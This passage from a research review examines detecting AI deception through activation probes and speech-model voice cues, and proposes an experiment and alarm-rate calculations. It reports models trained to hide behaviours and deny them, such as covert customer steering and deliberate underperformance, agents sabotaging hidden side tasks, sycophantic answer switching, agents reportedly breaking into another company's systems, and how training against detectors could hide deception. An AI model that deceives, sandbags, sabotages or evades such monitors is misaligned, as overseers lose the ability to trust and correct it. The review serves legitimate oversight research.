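The recovery to 1.000 is less helpful to an overseer than it looks. The better probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and half of them were conversations in which the model was supposed to lie. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying won't have such examples. The secret number was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Probes could still recover the number when the model had to work it out for itself, but none of the models deceived rivals reliably in that version of the game.

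Even if a probe can detect the truth in a model's activations, that information may not affect what the model does. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the better probe's direction, at most two answers in 1,000 became truthful. Jayabahu also doesn't claim that the same ambiguity caused the earlier failures, so we still don't know whether reward training can remove the signal.

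The results in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) have a related ambiguity. Probes could predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts and changes its answer at a late stage. The model may well keep the facts, but a probe can predict its next word without detecting that the word is a lie.

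### Lies that leave no trace in the transcript

Tests with instructed lies may not show how a probe would perform on a model that learned a secret during training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. One model assumed the user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew the truth.

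A probe based on the Goldowsky-Dill recipe did much worse on these models. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths cleared) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52. A new probe that read the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies.

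Part of the failure came from a poorly placed threshold. The first probe's AUROC on the trained models was 0.75. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 68% instead of 52%. Finding that threshold would again require known lies from the model being tested.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with larger probes and much more data (163,016 transcripts from 28 sources). Their method adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to two copies of a conversation, then inserts the answer "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Comparing the probe's scores for the two copies removes much of what is specific to that conversation.

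They tested seven kinds of model from Cooney and colleagues' study and an eighth of their own, with the reasoning removed. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that secretly underperformed in maths. In the case described earlier, where two models gave the same denial and only one was lying, the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

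However, a simpler method that didn't use the model's activations worked about as well. The researchers compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" and "No" to the added question, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. They had also kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged, which may have left out harder cases.

One of the models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denied doing so. With those customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With free users, for whom the model behaved normally, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest the model may not represent itself as having the goal of steering customers when it talks to free users. An overseer who tested the model only as a free user would miss that goal.

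The same probes also detected sabotage. In the SHADE-Arena tests, AI agents performed ordinary tasks, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probe identified the steps that served the side task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor based on another large model.

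These agents were following instructions to sabotage, so the test doesn't show that a probe would catch an agent that decided to sabotage on its own. The researchers also tested the probes on false answers that nobody had instructed the models to give. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's false claims about politically sensitive subjects, and the probes separated those answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

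### Probes on speech models

No one seems to have published a deception or truthfulness probe for a speech model or an audio language model. Researchers have used probes to study how models represent tone of voice, as described earlier, and a few have used them to predict errors.

Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked Qwen2-Audio questions that a recording didn't answer. Before the model began its reply, a probe predicted whether it would make up an answer, with an AUROC of 0.773. Measuring disagreement among ten sampled replies gave 0.506, no better than guessing, because the model usually made up an answer every time or not at all. The probe's score is uncertain because only 25 of the 235 questions were in the smaller of the probe's two classes, and 0.773 was the best of 16 versions.

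*Beyond Transcription* (2025) used a linear probe on the same model to predict when it would invent words while transcribing speech, with an accuracy of up to 70.2%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) trained classifiers on the attention patterns of two speech models for a similar purpose. None of these probes detects lies specifically, because an invented answer or transcript may be an honest error.

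Steering methods from text models may also need changes. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) steered audio language models away from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the evidence. It found that these methods were not enough because the bias shifted as the model reasoned about the audio, so the researchers had to adjust the activations throughout the reply.

An overseer could start with the part of a speech system that most resembles a text model. In a cascade, existing probes would work unchanged on the text model. In a thinker-talker system, the natural place for a probe is the Thinker. A model like Moshi would be harder to probe, but a probe is plausible there too, because some speech models have been found to use text-like layers.

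### Activations compared with the voice

| | Probe | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model's activations | A recording |
| Calibration | Known lies and truths from the model | The same, but no published examples |
| Cost | Low for the developer | Low for anyone |
| Information beyond the transcript | Sometimes a great deal | None in a cascade, unmeasured in other designs |

Access to activations helps mainly in detecting the kinds of lies a probe was trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies by four text models, giving the probes different levels of access to each model. Probes that used only the text of the reply had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and adding layers further from the output helped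 little. A probe trained on 100 examples with that closest layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 examples without it (0.92 against 0.90).

With full access and plenty of data, the average was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind of lie, giving the probe hidden layers made it slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probe may have learned details specific to the training lies.

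Activations can contain information that wording doesn't. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes for true and false statements with a classifier that saw only the words. After training on statements about cities, the classifier was right 50% of the time on negated statements about translations, while the probes on two models were right 96% and 99% of the time. That test measured the truth of statements rather than lying. Nobody has shown a comparable result for a speech model's voice.

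Probes also take little compute to run. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, Hollinsworth and colleagues' simplest probe has 24,582 parameters and their largest has about 7 million. The model computes the activations anyway, so the main extra computation is processing a follow-up question. Measuring pitch and pauses takes little compute too, so an overseer has no strong reason to choose voice analysis over probes to save compute.

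Any threshold calibrated for either signal may become outdated when the developer retrains the model. Training a model against either signal could also weaken the signal without removing the deception.

A speech model's voice would probably add very little to a good probe. Suppose the voice indicated deception as strongly as the strongest cue in *Cues to deception* (d = 0.34), and this evidence was independent of the probe's. Under the bell-curve assumptions, combining the two would raise a probe's AUROC of 0.90 by less than 0.01, and an AUROC of 0.67 to only about 0.69.

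The voice matters more to people who can't get the model's activations, who may include even official investigators. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, had seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

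A caller to a bank has much less access than that, and so does a journalist or consumer group that records calls to test the bank's agent. Even a weak vocal cue might help them decide which claims to question, provided the agent isn't a cascade and someone has established what the cue means for that model.

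## Testing a speech model's own voice for signs of deception

No published study appears to have made a speech model deceive someone and then analysed its voice. The closest studies either collected false statements without measuring how they sounded or tested audio language models that answered in writing.

### The nearest evidence

Researchers can easily obtain false statements in a synthetic voice. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three voice products for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. They wrote three prompts for each of 20 false claims: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request for a script that presented it as fact. Gemini Live repeated the claim in 14 of 60 replies and ChatGPT Voice in 13, while Alexa+ never did. Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice complied with about half of the requests for a script,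 sometimes in the style of a radio bulletin.

The audit scored only the content of these bulletins, not the voice. Comparing their voice with that of the same products' truthful answers would mainly show the difference between how a newsreader and an assistant speak. The scripts also would not deceive the person who requested them, though they might deceive later listeners.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to insincere speech. Most of its 616 participants talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to hold one of these positions, and participants' opinions shifted towards it. At least one of the positions presumably differed from what the model would have said by default. But an assigned opinion is not necessarily a lie, and the researchers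 coded rhetorical techniques such as hedging and praise, not sound. A separate synthesiser read the replies aloud, so the system was a cascade, and its voice could not have carried any information about sincerity beyond what was in the text and instructions.

Sycophancy is another source of possible lies. In *Hearing is Believing?*, described earlier for its steering experiments, researchers asked audio language models 4,319 questions about recordings, then gave them misleading cues and measured how often they abandoned a correct answer. When the cue suggested a particular wrong answer, more than 60% of the changed answers matched it in 14 of the 18 reported combinations of model and dataset. A model that switches in this way may be saying something it represents as false, but it may also have been guessing from the start or have come to favour the wrong answer. The benchmark scored only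 the models' choices and did not assess their voices.

Models also answer when they have no basis for an answer. Nesterenko and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio 235 questions that a human recording did not answer, and it made up an answer to 94.0% of them. Adding a sentence that allowed it to say it didn't know reduced this to 69.8%. As described earlier, a probe could partly predict these fabrications, but they may have been honest errors. The model gave its answers in writing, so there was no voice to analyze.

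A gap between a model's state and its answer can also arise without deception. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that models that handle several kinds of input often contain the information needed to answer a question about a recording but still answer wrongly. Having the models first describe the input in text improved performance by an average of 7.29% across seven models.

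### Do synthetic voices express real uncertainty?

If a speech model reliably sounded uncertain when it was uncertain, that would show that at least one internal state relevant to honesty affects its voice. The published work mostly shows that people can make a synthetic voice sound uncertain. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) used a synthesiser's settings to slow down the important words in temperature forecasts and lower their pitch slightly. The uncertainty was in the forecasts, and the researchers decided how it should sound.

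Synthetic voices can also follow social conventions without being told to. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 22 commercial voices from Google and OpenAI read the same 105-word passage ten times politely and ten times casually. The instructions did not mention speed, but every voice read more slowly when asked to be polite, and the difference was significant for 19 of them. One Google voice averaged 48.4 seconds for the polite version and 32.7 seconds for the casual one, an effect size (d) of 4.24, which is about 20 times the effect of lying on human pitch in *Cues to deception*.

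If the word "polite" alone can change the delivery this much, an instruction to lie might make the model imitate how people expect a liar to sound. A detector could then score very well by recognizing that imitation, without finding any sign of deception that the model had tried to hide.

Even in writing, most models' hedging words match their accuracy poorly unless prompting or training corrects them, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). The paper suggests that intonation and hesitation could also convey confidence, but does not test this.

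A test of vocal uncertainty would also need an independent measure of how uncertain the model is. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five such measures in audio language models. The measures that worked better on reasoning questions involved comparing the meanings of ten sampled answers or asking the model whether its answer was correct. On unanswerable questions, and on tests of whether models report sounds that aren't there, the best measure depended on the model and the test. Researchers would therefore have to validate their measure before they could say whether a hesitant voice reflected uncertainty.

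### Leakage in writing

Better evidence that models leak information comes from text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word and asked for a story that didn't mention or hint at it. A guesser, normally the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and chose the one that matched a given word. For five of the models, the guesses were right 64% to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. The stories never contained the secret word, but one written with the secret "lighthouse" described a man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

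Short jokes leaked nothing, apparently because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. A model seems to leak information only when it has a choice about what to produce. A model reading a fixed sentence can still vary its delivery in many ways, so its voice could in principle leak information that the text cannot. But if it reads everything in the same even tone, its voice will probably leak nothing, just as the stock joke did.

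Telling the models to avoid anything associated with the secret could also reverse the leak. Most of them then wrote so far from the secret that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. Accuracy for Llama 4 fell from 79% to 27%. A voice detector trained on one kind of lie might likewise do worse than chance on another.

Leakage also varied with model size. None was detected in Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but guesses about a 70-billion-parameter version were right 84% of the time. A negative result from a small speech model such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would therefore not rule out leakage in larger ones.

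Keeping a word secret is different from lying, and studies of games can also confuse lying with the effects of a player's role. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed the wording of 12 models playing Werewolf in Chinese. A few players in Werewolf are secretly wolves, and the villagers try to vote them out. Wolves used more words expressing certainty, and more expressing uncertainty, than villagers did. They also used more emotional intensifiers, but this difference disappeared when the researchers removed one word, *tai* ("too"), from their list. The researchers did not check which statements were false. Wolves also know who the other wolves are, so the differences may reflect the role rather than lying.

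### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment would have a speech model say the same sentence while representing it as true, as false or as unknown.

The model would act as a bank's agent with access to a written record. One instruction would apply in every ordinary call: tell the caller that the pending card has been canceled, whatever the record shows. Because the instruction never changes, a detector could not succeed by recognising an order to lie. Two further conditions would help to explain any difference in the voice:

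| Condition | Record | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Canceled | The caller wants to know about the card |
| Lie | Still pending | The caller wants to know about the card |
| Unknown | No entry | The caller wants to know about the card |
| Open falsehood | Still pending | The caller knows the sentence is false and has asked for a sound check |
| Acted liar | Canceled | The caller has asked the model to play a nervous liar |

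In half the trials, the required sentence would be "Your pending card is still on its way." Each record would then make one sentence true and the other false, so neither the record nor the sentence alone would reveal a lie.

An honest mistake caused by a wrong record does not need its own condition. If the record wrongly shows a cancellation, the model receives the same input as in the truth condition, so its voice will vary in the same way. Testing mistakes that the model makes by itself would require a separate set of questions that it tends to get wrong.

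Researchers would also have to check what the model represents as true. They could copy each conversation up to just before the reply and ask in writing, several times, what the record shows, much as Ren and colleagues did. Using a written record would avoid some of the trouble models have extracting facts from sound.

To keep the words the same in lies and truths, researchers could make the model say a set sentence, as Kuli did with Moshi, but the model might then process it as a script rather than its own claim. They could instead let the model answer freely and keep only replies with the right words, though this would discard many recordings and those left might be unrepresentative. Using both methods would show whether the choice affects the results. Researchers would also have to check every recording, because *OmniACBench* (2026) found that speaking models often fail to reproduce a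 given script. If the model garbled more lies than truths, dropping the garbled recordings could hide a real difference, so researchers should report how many they dropped from each condition.

Topic, voice and speaking style should vary at random, independently of whether the statement is true. Otherwise, the test could repeat the fault of the human corpus in which every lie was about a theft. Differences in how predictable the words are could also affect the results. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) found that people give slightly more prominence to words that are harder to predict from their context, and a false word may be harder to predict than a true one. The effect could carry over to synthetic voices, although *Investigating the Utility of Surprisal from Large Language Models for Speech Synthesis* (2023) found only fairly subtle differences when researchers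 gave a synthesiser information about how predictable the words were. The fixed instruction should make the required sentence predictable in every condition, and the open falsehoods provide a further check.

Tests could measure timing, pitch, loudness, speech rate and voice quality directly. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) does this because automatic transcripts can give unreliable counts of "um" and "uh". Direct measurements would also avoid a problem Kuli found, in which an emotion classifier mistook silence for sadness. The delay before the reply should be measured separately, since it can reflect computing time rather than delivery. People and models could also judge the same recordings, as they did in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), which varied pitch, loudness and duration while keeping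 the words fixed.

If lying affected the model's pitch as much as it affects people's (d = 0.21), the researchers would need about 356 lies and 356 truths for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Each should come from a different scenario, because 356 recordings of one sentence would mostly reveal the peculiarities of that sentence.

The researchers would train one detector on the audio, one on the text and one on both. With identical words, the text detector should have an AUROC of 0.5, and a higher score would reveal a flaw in the design. They should then repeat the test with the model choosing its own words, where the text detector may do much better. In that test, the combined detector's lead over the text detector would measure what the voice adds to the transcript. They should also test a cascade in the same way. Its synthesiser gets no information about which sentences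 are lies, so if the audio detector worked on its matched sentences, there would be a mistake in the experiment.

**Testing on new lies and new models.** A detector trained only on lies about bank cards should also be tested on other kinds, such as false denials of knowledge, flattering agreement and lies that a model learned in training. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes for text models this way. The detector should also be tested on voices and models not used in its training. For lies in games, the Werewolf data from Hollinsworth and colleagues are a useful template. They include 1,673 statements with a falsehood and 1,673 without one from each side, deceptive and honest, so a detector can't do well just by identifying the wolves.

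### Telling leakage from other results

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lies sound different from truths, unknown statements and open falsehoods | Leakage |
| Lies and unknown statements sound alike, and both differ from truths | Uncertainty |
| Lies and open falsehoods sound alike, and both differ from truths | A response to falsehood or surprising words, not deception |
| Lies resemble the acted liar, and the difference disappears when the model has to sound calm | Acted nervousness |
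| The difference disappears after the removal of garbled sentences | Speech errors |
| The cascade shows the same difference | A fault in the experiment |

Acted nervousness is the hardest case to separate from leakage. A model trained on films might sound tense whenever it internally represents itself as lying, even if no one asked it to act. An overseer could still use that cue, whatever its origin, but a developer might remove it by telling the model to sound relaxed. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with an instruction to sound calm and confident in every condition. If the signal remained, it would be closer to what the leakage hypothesis predicts, because the model would be failing to control it.

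In a thinker-talker model, researchers could also test whether the signal travels through the hidden states. While the model tells a lie, they would replace the states that reach the Talker with those from the matching truth, leaving the words unchanged. If the tension disappeared, the hidden states must have carried it. The steering experiments suggest that such a change can alter delivery, but they used emotions chosen in advance, while this test would use whatever difference lying itself produces.

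### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose that the experiment produced a detector that was right 70% of the time on lies and 70% of the time on truths. That would be a striking success. It corresponds to an effect size of about 1.05, five times the effect of lying on human pitch. If an overseer then used the detector on 1,000 statements, 10 of them lies, the expected results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
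|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Truths | 297 | 693 | 990 |
| Total | 304 | 696 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 304 alarms, or 2.3%, would be for actual lies. Checking 304 statements at random would find about three lies, so checking the flagged statements instead would find more than twice as many.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.7% for half of the alarms to be correct, assuming the same seven lies are caught.

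### Asking the same model again

The calculation so far uses each statement once. Unlike an interrogator with a suspect, an overseer can restore the conversation to the moment before the model's reply and have the model answer again, as many times as necessary, with no memory of the earlier attempts.

This could turn a very weak cue into a strong one. Averaging n independent measurements leaves the difference between lies and truths unchanged but divides the random variation by √n, so the effect size grows:

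d(n) = d × √n

A cue with d = 0.21 classifies a single statement with 54% accuracy. If the overseer averages the cue over a batch of 100 independent statements, all lies or all truths, d rises to 0.21 × 10 = 2.1 and accuracy to about 85%. But if only one batch in 100 consisted of lies, only about one alarm in 18 would be correct. With 400 statements per batch, accuracy would reach 98% and about one alarm in three would be correct.

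The word "independent" carries most of this argument. Suppose the agent always says "canceled" at a high pitch because of how that word sounds in its training recordings. All 100 repetitions will then be too high, and averaging them will give a very precise measurement of the wrong thing. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two statements of a batch, the formula becomes:

d(n) = d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

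As n grows, the second term under the root vanishes and d(n) approaches d/√ρ, a limit that no amount of sampling can pass. For d = 0.21:

| Correlation between errors | d after 100 statements | Accuracy after 100 statements | Limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 85% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 77% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 62% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 56% | 56% |

Even if the correlation between statements is only 0.1, 100 statements provide about as much information as nine independent ones. If the model's output has no randomness, every repetition produces the same recording, so the correlation is 1 and repetition adds no information.

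Nobody has measured this correlation for vocal cues in a speech model, but results from written answers are a reason for caution. In the test by Nesterenko and colleagues, all ten sampled replies had the same outcome for 92% of the unanswerable questions, so ten samples were hardly more informative than one.

The Werewolf study's results are more hopeful. A score based on wording separated wolves from villagers with an AUROC of 0.559 after one turn (d = 0.21) and 0.642 after three. Averaging three independent turns would be expected to yield only about 0.60, so something else probably contributed. Cui and colleagues point out that not every player had three turns, so the two figures cover different speakers. The differences in emotional wording also grew in later rounds.

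An overseer could remove part of the correlation by changing the record so that the same sentence became true, collecting 100 audio samples of the model saying it, and comparing them with the samples from when it was false. Peculiarities of the sentence and the voice would appear in both sets and cancel out. Anything else that changed along with the record would remain, so the experiment needs its other conditions.

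Repeating the recordings would not help with a cascade, because its delivery adds nothing to the text. Repetition would also be harder for outsiders. A consumer group could call a bank's agent 100 times with the same question, but it couldn't change the bank's record to get matching true answers for comparison, and the agent's fixed voice and stock phrases would tend to produce the same errors on every call.
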